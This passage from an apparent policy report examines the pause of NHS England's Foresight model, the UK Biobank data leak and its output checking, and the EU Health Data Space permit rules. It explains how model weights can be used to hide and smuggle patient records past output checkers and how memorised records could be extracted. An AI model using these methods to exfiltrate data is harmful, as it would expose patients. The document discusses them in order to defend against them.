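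Three weeks later the joint IT committee emailed NHS England, recommending a pause and asking it to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Neither GP body said the project was unlawful. David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes. He told Pulse that NHS England had promised verbally to improve them (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). Kamila Hawthorne, the RCGP's chair, said in a statement that she wanted to be sure that data "isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

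NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. In its defence, it said that only approved researchers had worked on the data, that nobody could reach it from outside the environment, and that staff checked all results to make sure none could identify a patient. Even if all of this was true, it did not answer the doctors' question, which was whether the researchers had permission to use GP data in this way.

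NHS England also ended the consortium's power to approve new projects and sent them to the Advisory Group for Data instead, according to medConfidential, which cites the minutes of the group's 5 June meeting. A week later the group considered the waiting proposals and declined to support most of them. medConfidential takes this as proof that the consortium's own standards had been too low.

That may be right, but a refusal from this group does not necessarily mean that a project's purpose is wrong. The minutes of its 5 June meeting, NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), show that it declined to support a study of heart-valve patients even though it broadly supported the aim. One reason was that the forms were inconsistent about whether the work was research or a service evaluation.

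### Two inquiries without a published result

Neither NHS England nor the ICO appears to have published the findings of its inquiry. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record that an official updated the advisory group on Foresight in a confidential session, but not what the official said. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it.

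medConfidential, which had pressed for the investigation and is strongly critical of HDR UK, has given an account of the regulator's conclusions. Its post *The Adolescent Health Study*, written after August 2026, says the ICO decided that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, the body that determines why and how to use personal data. It also says the ICO found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted that it was a COVID-19 project because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance. If this is accurate, the regulator relied on the project's own description of its purpose. Outsiders cannot check medConfidential's account without the ICO's report.

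In August 2026 the research team posted a preprint, a paper released before journal review. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, the team says that before the pause it had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training data. It had also generated predictions of direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes and begun to evaluate them, but had not yet asked to export the results. People outside the environment therefore have no figures to show how well Foresight works.

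medConfidential concludes that the partners had no basis for their claims of success. The criticism is fair for the strongest claims, such as the statement in NHS England's case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". But NHS England halted the project before the team requested any results, so their absence does not suggest that the model performed badly.

The group also argues that HDR UK was controlling access, and cites as proof the preprint's instruction to write to the Data Science Centre for the data. A contact address is weak evidence of control, but the centre's approvals board decided which projects could go ahead, which is a better reason to ask who was really in charge.

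### Did a general model fit a pandemic purpose?

The researchers had a serious argument that it did. In the project summary published by HDR UK, they point out that most models built during the pandemic answered a single narrow question, such as a hospital patient's risk of dying from COVID-19, and were little help when the question changed. They argue that a general model's breadth made it useful for COVID-19, because it could respond to a new variant, treatment or pandemic without researchers having to start again.

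Ellershaw and colleagues' plans for testing the model were consistent with this. They planned to predict the risk of about 1,500 diseases, both in the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over the whole of 2023, and to compare the results with a simpler statistical model. The pandemic disrupted care for many other conditions, and the official purposes explicitly include its indirect effects on access to services. Studying those effects would need data on much more than COVID-19.

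But the same talk gives three aims for the project, and only one mentions COVID-19. The first is to show that the NHS can train AI on national data, and the third is to stimulate debate about using NHS data "to optimize all patient care". NHS England's case study also says the team hoped to expand beyond COVID-19 research. Most health research might help in a pandemic, so if that is enough for a model to count as COVID-19 research, the restriction excludes very little.

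The code, the list of datasets and the access logs would show that approved people had trained a general model on GP data, but not whether this was "in relation to COVID-19". The BMA and the researchers could agree on every fact about the training run and still disagree about that, because it depends on how to read a phrase from 2020 and on what the GP bodies thought they were agreeing to. The project summary was clear enough that sending it to those bodies in 2023 would probably have revealed the disagreement before training began.

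In minutes quoted by medConfidential, NHS England's Advisory Group for Data later recommended that project applications be transparent about any plan to create models. For eight projects that used the pandemic data, it also asked NHS England to review future amendments carefully against the COVID-19 direction. Checking amendments is sensible because a large change in purpose can look minor when it is added to an existing agreement.

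The law has also changed since then. Under a 2026 direction, NHS England may share the same GP data with approved health studies on any subject if the patient has explicitly consented. If a patient lacks capacity, someone such as a relative can instead advise that the patient would want to take part. medConfidential describes this as tearing up the COVID-only promise. The direction does allow research beyond COVID-19, but only on people who joined a particular study. Training a model on data from almost everyone in England without asking them individually would still need another legal basis.

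### What a trained model might give away

Foresight never left NHS England's environment. Ellershaw and colleagues say the model and its predictions had to stay there, under the same agreement as the data. This cautious rule postponed a difficult decision. If the team had asked to take the model out, someone would have had to establish what it contained.

Output checkers cannot read a model as they read a table, but they can calculate how much it could store. Foresight's 243 million parameters, at 32 bits each, can store about 7.8 billion bits. That is less than one bit for each of the roughly 8 billion medical events, so the model can't hold everyone's full history. It could still hold some people's, and models tend to memorise sequences that are repeated or unusual.

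De-identification does not remove this risk. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Her name has been removed from her record, but the dates she gave birth are probably unique to her and are linked to every other event in it. Someone who knew those dates could enter them into a released model and prompt it to continue the record. If the model had memorised her history, the output might include her real diagnoses. The risk would depend partly on how precisely the model represents dates.

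Testing whether an attacker can tell who was in the training data would reveal little here, because the data covered almost everyone in England. A more useful test would withhold some patients' records from training, then give the model part of each patient's history and compare how well it fills in rare details for patients it trained on and for those it did not. If it did much better on the patients it trained on, that would suggest memorisation. Testers would have to examine the worst cases as well as the average, since a model can be safe for nearly everyone and still expose a few people.

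Passing such a test only shows that particular attacks failed. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, gives a guarantee that covers attacks nobody has tried. If an attacker's method wrongly identifies a person as part of the training data with probability f, it can correctly identify someone who was included with probability at most e^ε × f. If ε is 1 and f is 1 per cent, the limit is about 2.7 per cent.

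However, noise strong enough to hide one patient also makes it harder to learn from a handful of patients. NHS England promotes Foresight partly as a way to study rare diseases and minority groups. These patients are the most exposed if the model memorises records, but they are also the most likely to lose out if noise is added to prevent memorisation.

medConfidential alleges that the Foresight team had not worked out how to prove that the model contained no personal data. The team's talk lists tests of accuracy and of performance across age, sex and ethnic groups, but no test for memorisation. This was a smaller omission while the model had to stay inside, though it would have been a good reason to refuse a request for release.

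Keeping the model inside the environment also makes mistakes easier to correct. To remove one person's record, NHS England could delete Foresight and train it again without the record in about four days. If copies had left the environment, it could not be sure of deleting them all. ZME Science, a popular science site, says it is impossible to remove a person's record from a trained model, which is too pessimistic for Foresight. Luc Rocher, a data privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by the site, calls private generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and recommends keeping them under strict NHS control.

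Like the invented hospital model, even a model that had memorised nothing could be misused once exported. An employer might use it to screen out people likely to need long absences. A privacy check would not detect this risk, because the employer would learn nothing about any patient in the training data. Limiting the export of files or models, whether to protect UK Biobank's participants or to prevent misuse of dangerous biology, is valuable partly because the custodian can still decide who uses them.

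### Keeping the model and releasing the findings

medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers build and test models inside the TRE and take out only what they learn. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that the steroid dexamethasone helped certain patients with COVID-19. Doctors could act on that result without a copy of the trial's data. Such a finding is short enough for an output checker to read, and other scientists can challenge it. medConfidential contrasts this with a large model file that may have patient data embedded in it.

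This would suit much medical research, including most of the questions in Foresight's COVID-19 evaluation. The team could publish how accurately the model predicted hospital admissions, which groups it failed for, and which earlier events were associated with higher risk. Output checkers would still have to look for groups so small that someone in them could be identified, as they do with any table.

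A published summary of risk factors would lose much of the detail that a large model can use, and it would not be enough for a model whose value lies in predicting what will happen to an individual patient. A doctor who wants a forecast needs to run the model on that patient's record. The preprint calls for "real-time model deployment", which medConfidential considers reckless for a model that nobody outside the team has assessed.

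NHS England could keep the model inside its environment and let hospitals send it questions, refusing any outside the approved purpose. It would then have to run a clinical service from an environment designed for research, and check the answers for leaks. It would also be reasonable to require published, independently checked results before any hospital could use the service. For a model trained on the pandemic GP data, NHS England would still have to agree with the doctors which questions fall within the COVID-19 purpose.

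## UK Biobank: approved researchers and data offered for sale

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers it recruited between 2006 and 2010. They gave biological samples, answered questions about their health, and agreed that approved researchers anywhere in the world could use their data for health research in the public interest. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed the charity to say that someone was offering this data for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba.

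Foresight and its predictions had to stay inside NHS England's environment, but UK Biobank let researchers take results away without anyone checking the files first. In June 2026 the charity published an investigation (UK Biobank, 2026) by an Oversight Committee of three trustees and two outside members of its information governance committee. The investigators criticised the charity openly, but they relied on the hospitals involved for much of their information and could verify little of it.

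### What the sellers had

UK Biobank's staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer participant-level data, in which each row describes one person.

| Project the data came from | What the seller showed | How it got out |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | An advertisement for records on all 500,000 participants, and screenshots of some of them | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a registered colleague's login |
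| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with the China-Japan Union Hospital | A screenshot containing participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to this project | Unexplained; a dataset the hospital got from the seller came from a different project, in Shanghai |
| Tongji Hospital | An extract with some health outcomes | A temporary employee, also unregistered, got in through a registered researcher's account |

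In the two cases with an explanation, UK Biobank had approved the institution and the project but not the person who took the data. The participant codes helped its staff identify which project a screenshot came from, but not who had made it.

The data had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. It is unclear how much of it the sellers held, because the seller who advertised all 500,000 records showed UK Biobank only screenshots. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought anything, although its own contractor obtained the Tongji extract. UK Biobank banned the institutions. The ICO, the data protection regulator, has opened a criminal inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank committed an offence.

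### From application to export

A project on UK Biobank's data normally goes through five steps.

1. The institution shows that it has a record of health research and works in a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background.
2. The researchers describe what they want to study, which data they need, and why the work is health-related and in the public interest. The charity's staff and its Access Committee review the application, and some applications also go to its ethics advisers.
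3. The institution signs a material transfer agreement, a standard contract that usually lasts three years. It may use the data only for the approved research and may not sell it or pass it on.
4. The researchers complete their training and receive a workspace on the Research Analysis Platform. DNAnexus, a US software company, built this cloud service, and it runs on Amazon's machines in the UK.
5. They analyse the data, take their results off the platform, publish them and return a copy to UK Biobank.

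For years the fourth step was simpler because researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. When the platform opened to all researchers in 2021, only whole genome sequences had to stay on it. UK Biobank ended most other downloads in mid-2024, and by that August it had marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable.

The block covered the files that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still export files they had made themselves, since they needed their results for publication. If someone copied participants' records into a new file, the platform treated the file as results and allowed the export. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* clearly forbids exporting any individual-level data, including variables that researchers create on the platform, but the platform did not enforce this rule.

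The committee believes the people in all three cases altered the data and then exported it this way. The exports broke UK Biobank's download policy, and offering the data to outsiders also broke the contract.

### Checks on people, files and purpose

UK Biobank had more controls than the incident might suggest, including some that continued after approval.

| Control | What it examines | Its weakness |
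|---|---|---|
| Background checks, registration and training | People | Someone else can use a registered person's account |
| Review of the application | Purpose | It takes place before the work starts |
| Block on downloading supplied files | Files | It does not cover altered copies |
| Alerts about unusual downloads | Files | They arrive after the download |
| Annual report from each institution | People and purpose | It relies on the institution's word |
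| Comparison of publications with the application | People and purpose | It covers only what researchers publish |

The last of these is a form of purpose-of-use assurance. UK Biobank's staff check that publications and patents match the approved project and that the authors are registered researchers, and ask for an explanation if either does not match. This could catch a team that had approval to study heart disease and then published a paper on intelligence, but not a company that keeps its findings to itself or someone who sells the data.

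The approved purposes have also become broader. At first, UK Biobank released specific data to answer a specific question. In 2016 and 2017 it began to accept exploratory projects, which look for patterns without a hypothesis. Almost any analysis of health data fits an exploratory purpose, so a publication is unlikely to fall outside one. The committee says some researchers have used the data outside their approved purpose, including for work that was not health research, but it does not say how often.

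UK Biobank counted its review of publications as its "safe outputs" control under the Five Safes, but the files behind a paper have already left the platform by the time the charity reads the paper. HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* says that this part of the charity's approach "lagged behind best practice", since most secure environments for health data check outputs before release. *Trust without safeguards*, an opinion article from the BMJ's publisher, calls UK Biobank an outlier for similar reasons. It argues that researchers are not experts in disclosure risk, so someone else should decide what they may take out.

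### Warnings before April

The charity already ranked the loss or publication of data as its most serious strategic risk. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until the charity could check exports, but researchers could still use hospital diagnoses without such checks. In March 2026, a month before the listings came to light, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) described the charity as claiming to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking".

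Researchers had also been leaking data by accident. Journals commonly require them to publish their code, and many put it on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Some uploaded participants' data along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* summarises a Guardian investigation that found dozens of such exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

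Luc Rocher, the Oxford privacy researcher who wanted the NHS to keep strict control of models like Foresight, tracks UK Biobank's requests to GitHub to remove files. Rocher had counted 110 requests by late April, covering 197 collections of code, and reported the count on a forum as Cynddl, in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*.

The Guardian's reporter also tested whether the data was anonymous. With a volunteer's permission, the reporter found their hospital records using only their month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026), responded to the investigation by assuring participants that there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". The volunteer had consented, but many participants' relatives and colleagues would know the same facts about them without having to ask. The committee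 was more cautious and called for new research into the risk, taking account of what the latest AI models can do.

Other warnings were about who was using the data and why. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial in the BMJ, a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained the data. In 2025 intelligence officials raised concerns about access from China, which accounted for one in five successful applications.

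The GitHub leaks were careless and the Xianyu listings were deliberate, so they need different remedies. Researchers cannot upload participant data by mistake if they have none on their own computers. But better checks on the platform do not affect copies that were already downloaded. More than 4,000 projects downloaded data before the 2024 change. About 1,200 of them were still running in April 2026, and around 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted their copies after their contracts ended.

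### How output checking works

In a TRE with output checking, researchers cannot copy a file straight to their own computers. They place it in a holding area, often called an airlock, and explain what it contains. A checker then works through roughly these steps:

1. Confirm that no row describes a single person.
2. Look for small groups. HIC Services' *Requesting work (outputs) out of the TRE* requires groups of at least five, with any smaller count shown as "<5".
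3. Test whether a reader could work out a hidden number from the totals, or from tables the project has already taken out.
4. Release the file, or send it back with the changes it needs.

Suppose researchers in the invented hospital project want to export this table about the patients at one small hospital:

| Age | Treated for alcohol dependence | Not treated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 14 | 86 | 100 |
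| 50–79 | 22 | 98 | 120 |
| 80 and over | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 184 | 221 |

The table contains no names, but if you know your 84-year-old neighbour was a patient there, you can tell that she has been treated for alcohol dependence, because she is the only patient of that age.

Replacing her 1 with "<5" does not hide it if the total stays at 37, because 37 − 14 − 22 = 1. Under UK Biobank's guidance on publishing results, hidden counts are left out of totals, so the column would add up to 36. A checker could instead merge the two older groups, which gives 23 treated patients out of 121. That protects the neighbour unless the researchers also export a table for patients aged 50 to 79 only. That table would show 22 out of 120, and anyone could find her by subtracting it from the merged group. The checker therefore needs a record of everything the project has already exported.

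A minimum count can also fail by itself. If the hospital had six patients over 80 and all six had received the treatment, the table would satisfy the rule of five and still reveal something private about each of them.

### Why large AI files are harder

UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform, and it estimates that checking files manually would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had decided before the incident to automate most of this work. Its *Output Checking System (formerly badged Airlock Software) for Research Analysis Platform* splits the purchase between two suppliers, one to build the airlock and another to build a "decision engine" that would assess the files. The committee's report describes the engine as AI-enabled.

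Even an accurate engine would need staff to review the files it flags. Suppose one file in 10,000 contains participants' records, and the engine catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 files it would flag about 101, and only one would be a real leak. Staff would have to examine the other 100 or so while the files' owners waited.

AI also produces files that neither a person nor a simple rule can judge. A minimum count of five can't be applied to a model's weights, because they aren't counts of people. Models can also produce an embedding for each participant, which is a list of numbers summarising that person's record. A file of embeddings looks like random numbers, but it has one row per person and may reveal their diagnoses to someone with the right software. UK Biobank's rules forbid exporting such a file, but a checker might not recognise it.

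Someone could also smuggle data out in a model file. A model the size of Foresight has 243 million weights. If a thief overwrote the last binary digit of each one, the file could hold 486 yes-or-no facts about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants. The model would behave almost exactly as before, so a checker who tested it would probably find nothing wrong. Rounding every weight before release would destroy the hidden data, but not anything the model had memorised in training. The committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it asked for a faster review of the problem.

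For these reasons, it goes a little too far in claiming that the April incident "should no longer be possible" once output checking is in place. Checking would stop someone from exporting a plain table of records, as the people in April apparently did, but a patient thief could still photograph the screen, and a skilled one might hide data in a model.

### Closed since April

On 23 April, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone and stopped the calculations running on it. It told researchers to expect access again in early May. Collins promised participants a strict limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of exports for suspicious behaviour, and an automated checking system "around the end of this year".

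The size limit would have been a weak barrier. Twenty yes-or-no diagnoses for each of 500,000 people fit in 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photographs. Daily monitoring might have revealed someone taking out many small files, but only after some had left.

In June the committee set a stricter condition, that the platform stay closed until UK Biobank could check outputs, by hand if necessary. It expected the automated system in early 2027, although the detailed schedule in the same report shows the decision engine being finished between April and June. The plan changed again when Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would not be able to take out any results. Manual checking with "only limited capacity" would follow later in the year, and automated checking by early 2027.

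The platform did not reopen in September. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depended on outside experts finding the platform secure and on approval from the public bodies that supply health records. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins reported on 22 October that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but the charity was still waiting for the approvals. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a meeting on 16 December, refers to the "staged reopening" and announces a discussion of what researchers can take off the platform.

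As of early December 2026, UK Biobank does not appear to have begun either manual or automated checking. The automated system is due in 2027, later than Collins told participants in April.

### The government's guidance on genomic data

The government has limited direct power over UK Biobank. Merron (2026), a health minister, told Parliament in *UK Biobank* that the charity is "operationally independent". When the listings became public, the UK government (2026) promised guidance on the control of data from research studies.

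The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) followed on 2 July. It sets out how the government expects government-funded holders of human genomic data to decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when applicants are abroad. The guidance seems to cover UK Biobank, because its main funders include two public bodies, the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in the NHS, says in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) that, under the guidance, holders are expected to use secure data environments, with security measures based on the Five Safes.

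The guidance is about genomic data, but the tables offered for sale in April included diagnoses and other health data. Whole genomes were the one kind of data that researchers had never been able to download. The guidance would not obviously apply to a funded study with detailed medical histories but no genomes, even though a leak of that study's data could cause the same harm.

### Oversight after approval

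Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the incident to argue that reviewing researchers before they get access is not enough. They want proportionate oversight to continue for as long as anyone uses the data, and institutions to be accountable for what happens to it afterwards.

An approval records who was on a project and what they intended to do on a certain date, but in at least two of the three cases someone else was using the account. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed the listings, and it learned of them from a stranger's email. It then had to get archived logs from its supplier to find out what data had left the platform, and the committee warns that these logs may be incomplete. Regular review of good logs might have revealed the shared accounts earlier.

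In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one researcher called keeping participant-level data on the platform the most important change. This view favours barriers over monitoring, and it is probably right for theft. But keeping data on the platform does little to prevent misuse by people who follow the export rules, such as a team that uses approved data for an unapproved study and exports only summary tables. To catch that, someone has to compare the team's work with its application while the study is under way.

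Output checkers are well placed to do this, because they already read results before release. A checker with the application open could ask why a project on heart disease was exporting figures on intelligence by ancestry. Checking tables this way would add little work. But checkers are trained to spot results that could identify people, and many scientists would object if the same staff could hold back a result because it seemed off topic. It would be safer for the checker to refer the question to the committee that approved the project, and to release the file in the meantime unless the result could cause serious harm.

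Delay is the drawback that researchers feel most. After the closure, they told UK Biobank about missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and milestones for funded projects, and the charity later gave every project an extra six months. But most of this delay came from closing a platform that had no export checks. Routine checking should cause much less delay if there are enough staff. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* shows that another large British health study already uses an airlock with both automated and manual controls.

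Keeping the data on one platform also makes results harder to reproduce. A critic has to apply for access to the data, rather than just asking the researchers for it, and may have to pay for computing time. The dataset also changes as participants withdraw, and 158 had confirmed by 22 May that they were leaving. A shared platform can make checking easier for people who do get access, because they can all use the same files and software.

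UK Biobank has granted temporary exemptions from the download ban to projects that need more graphics processors than its platform can offer, or software that the platform lacks. Some AI projects, which are among the most likely to produce large, unreadable files, could therefore qualify to hold participants' data on their own machines. About 200 institutions had some kind of exemption, mostly until the end of 2026. The plan to use UK Biobank data in tenancies on national supercomputers could reduce the need for exemptions, as long as the home TRE checks what comes back.

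Researchers may also worry about who reads their work before publication. Checkers see results months before rivals do, and both drug companies and universities use UK Biobank. UK Biobank already publishes a summary of every project, so a topic is rarely secret, but a promising drug target or an unpublished method can be valuable. Automated checking would reduce the number of people who see each file. UK Biobank could also bar staff who check files from working on competing research, and give each team a record of who opened its files.

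## The European Health Data Space: purposes set by law and checked by permit

UK Biobank sets its own rules on what researchers may do with its data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) makes rules of this kind law in every member state. It creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS). One chapter governs secondary use, which means using health records for something other than the patient's own care, such as research, statistics or training an AI model.

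Anyone who wants to do this must apply to a health data access body, a public authority that each member state designates. If the regulation lists the purpose and the application meets the other conditions, the access body issues a data permit, which sets out who may use which data and for what purpose. The work then takes place in a secure processing environment, the regulation's name for a TRE.

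Under Article 60, custodians such as hospitals must supply their data once the access body has issued a permit, whereas NHS England and UK Biobank chose who could use theirs. Custodians can point out trade secrets, and the access body then decides how to protect them. Under Article 71, patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not remove their records from projects that already have a permit, and countries may make exceptions to the opt-out for some work in the public interest.

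### Rules that start in 2029

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of the chapter on secondary use applies from 26 March 2029. It applies to human genetic data, clinical trial data and a few other categories from 26 March 2031.

Much of the detail is still missing. By 26 March 2027 the European Commission must adopt templates for applications and permits (Article 70) and requirements for secure processing environments (Article 73(5)). As of early December 2026 it does not appear to have adopted either. Komulainen, a Finnish official, counts 28 implementing acts in the presentation *EHDS-asetukseen liittyvä komiteatyö* (2026). These acts are the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the regulation. The committee of member states that votes on them planned to deal with 18 by the March deadline.

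The Commission has finished some of the others. In April 2026 it set up the board that coordinates the national authorities, according to *Det europeiske helsedataområdet* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. Europalov also lists rules from September on how to describe datasets. That month the Commission consulted on a draft about the network that will link the national systems. According to Europalov's summary, *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026), the draft includes a tool for access bodies to tell each other about enforcement measures, such as withdrawn permits.

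### What the law allows and forbids

Article 53 lists six purposes, and only public bodies can rely on the first three.

| Permitted purpose | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| (a) Public interest in public or occupational health | Public bodies, or others working on their behalf |
| (b) Health policymaking and regulation | Public bodies, or others working on their behalf |
| (c) Statistics on health or care | Public bodies, or others working on their behalf |
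| (d) Vocational or higher education in health or care | Any applicant |
| (e) Scientific research related to health or care, including product development and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms" | Any applicant |
| (f) Improving care and treatment | Any applicant |

Article 54 then prohibits certain uses of data obtained through a permit:

- taking decisions that harm a person or group
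- discriminating against people in jobs, insurance, credit or similar matters
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products or services, with tobacco, illicit drugs and weaponry among the examples
- activities that conflict with ethical provisions in national law.

*D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first list is complete and the second only gives examples. A use that fits none of the six purposes is therefore unlawful even if Article 54 does not mention it. The guideline is not binding. It comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health agencies prepare for the new system.

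Most AI developers would apply under purpose (e), which is broad. Andacheh and colleagues think it covers innovation and AI if the work is scientifically rigorous and relevant to public health. Foresight would probably have been easier to defend under Article 53, which does not limit research to any one disease. Reviewers would still have had to ask whether the model needed so many people's records.

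Patient groups worry about this breadth. The European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) points out that the regulation never defines "public interest", so countries may interpret it differently. A German member of the forum is similarly concerned about "scientific interest", which it describes as the test for access in Germany. Broad purposes spare legislators from amending a narrow list whenever a new kind of research appears, but they leave the real limits on a project to be set by each permit.

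The ministry in the invented hospital project would care about the reference to weaponry. Under Article 68(2), an access body must consider risks to national defence, security and public order before it issues a permit, but its staff might not recognise a dangerous virology project. The regulation names several authorities for access bodies to cooperate with, including those for data protection, medical devices and AI. It names none for biosecurity, although the list is not exhaustive.

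Some data may be available without this check. Article 51 requires holders to make available "data on pathogens that impact human health", and Article 60(5) requires holders of non-personal health data to provide it through open databases with unrestricted access. Read literally, these articles place a viral sequence with no link to a patient in an open database, where nobody asks users why they want it. Article 51(4) lets member states add stricter safeguards for human genetic data, biobanks and some other categories, but not for pathogens. These rules make sense if the only danger is to patients' privacy.

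### One company's application

Suppose a company wants to train a model to detect early lung cancer, using the chest scans and records of 300,000 patients from several hospitals. Its application would go through seven steps.

1. The company applies. It names everyone who will use the data, selects purpose (e), and explains the intended use and the expected benefit. It must also justify its need for pseudonymised records instead of anonymous data, describe its safeguards against misuse, and list the software and computing power it needs. The access body publishes the application soon after receiving it.
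2. The access body's staff assess whether the purpose is on the list, whether the company needs all the data it has asked for, and whether it has the right expertise and safeguards. If national law requires an ethics review, they check that too. They have three months from receiving a complete application and can take three more.
3. The access body issues a permit with a detailed description of the purpose, the names of the authorised people and any special conditions. The permit can last up to ten years, with one extension of up to ten more.
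4. The hospitals supply the data within three months, or six if the access body agrees. The access body then normally has two months to make it available.
5. The company trains its model in the secure processing environment.
6. The company asks to download the model, and the access body checks that the file contains no personal data.
7. The company publishes its results within 18 months of finishing its work on the data.

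If everyone takes the full time allowed, the company waits eight months for the data after submitting a complete application, or 14 months with both extensions.

Only the second step requires anyone to judge the purpose. If all the data comes from one hospital, that hospital may do much of the judging itself. Article 72 lets member states designate experienced organisations as "trusted health data holders", which assess applications for their own data and recommend a decision. A hospital with this status knows its records well, but it may also hope to work with the applicant. The access body makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

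### The evidence for a stated purpose

The applicant has to prove that its purpose is permitted. Most of the evidence is the applicant's own account: the application, a research protocol, a data management plan, and a binding commitment not to use the data for anything else. Andacheh and colleagues advise reviewers not to make assumptions and to keep asking until the applicant has answered every question. They also advise reviewers to record that they have considered the prohibited uses.

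The guideline adds that if an application does not fit the purpose the applicant chose, the access body may have to consider whether it fits a different one and inform the applicant. This is fair to a researcher who chose the wrong purpose by mistake, but it could also help a dishonest applicant find a description that will be accepted.

Some parts of an application are harder to disguise. Reviewers can check the qualifications of the people listed. The requested tools and extra datasets can also reveal a project's real purpose. A lung cancer team would struggle to explain why it needed software for modelling viral proteins, or why it wanted to bring in a list of insurance customers. Reviewers would also want to know if the team's company owned an insurer. Andacheh and colleagues want a common EU standard for how thoroughly access bodies investigate applicants, including what a company and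 its subsidiaries do.

None of this requires reviewers to look at patients' records, so it is mainly the applicant who loses confidentiality. Rivals can read about a company's plans before it receives any data. Under the guideline, access bodies should request no more detail than they need, to avoid exposing trade secrets. A company with a new method may therefore keep its description general, which makes it harder for reviewers to see what it intends to build.

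### What would reveal a change of purpose

Suppose the company follows its plan for a year and then uses the same records to train a second model, which predicts who will need expensive care. It intends to sell this model to insurers. This would break the terms of its permit and probably Article 54.

The access body's logs offer the best chance of discovering that a team is using data for a purpose its permit doesn't cover. Article 73 requires logs that identify users and show what they did. These must be kept for as long as an auditor would need to verify the work, and access logs must be kept for at least one year. An auditor who saw a lung cancer team training a model to predict hospital bills, for example, would have an obvious reason to question the team.

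But someone has to read the logs. The regulation requires regular audits of the secure processing environments, partly by outsiders, and correction of any weaknesses found. Access bodies must also report every two years on their audits of users, but the regulation sets no minimum number of audits. Andacheh and colleagues say that a monitoring system for identifying possible misuse needs further exploration.

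The technology is unfinished as well. *From regulation to realisation* (Tauscher, Kari and Gersch, 2026) designs an environment to meet the EHDS rules and evaluates it against realistic scenarios. The design worked well for rules that translate into fixed steps or barriers, such as giving each permit its own workspace. Enforcing the conditions of a permit and keeping a complete audit trail remained open problems. A condition such as "only for lung cancer" is much harder to turn into a rule that software can apply than a list of the people named on the permit.

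*D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies on the implementation* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum requirements for these environments, which the Commission may use in its own rules. The requirements deliberately avoid prescribing particular technologies, so a supercomputing centre could perhaps host an environment in an opaque tenancy like those planned at Bristol. Whoever ran the environment for the access body would still have to keep records of what its users did.

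The check on downloads would probably miss the second model. Article 73 requires access bodies to make sure that users download only non-personal data, but it does not require them to compare a file with the purpose on the permit. Like UK Biobank, they will also have difficulty deciding whether a large model contains someone's records.

Publication may come too late to help, because if the company used its data for the full ten years of a permit, it could wait eleven and a half years after receiving the permit before publishing anything. Article 61 does not specify whether the company must release the model or only describe its findings. The regulation's own list of offences that lead to fines also omits failure to publish, although member states can set penalties for it and an access body can exclude the company from the system.

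The public register could be a more useful check. The access body must publish each permit or refusal, with its reasons, within 30 working days of the decision. It must also publish applications soon after they arrive, so under the EHDS the GPs' representatives could have read about Foresight before anyone approved it. Patients, journalists and rival companies could also compare a finished product with its permit, and anyone whose rights or interests were harmed could complain to the access body. This public scrutiny is a real safeguard, because outsiders raised the alarm about both Foresight and the UK Biobank listings.

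An access body that finds a breach can demand information, stop the work, withdraw the permit and exclude the user from the system for up to five years. It can also impose fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a company |
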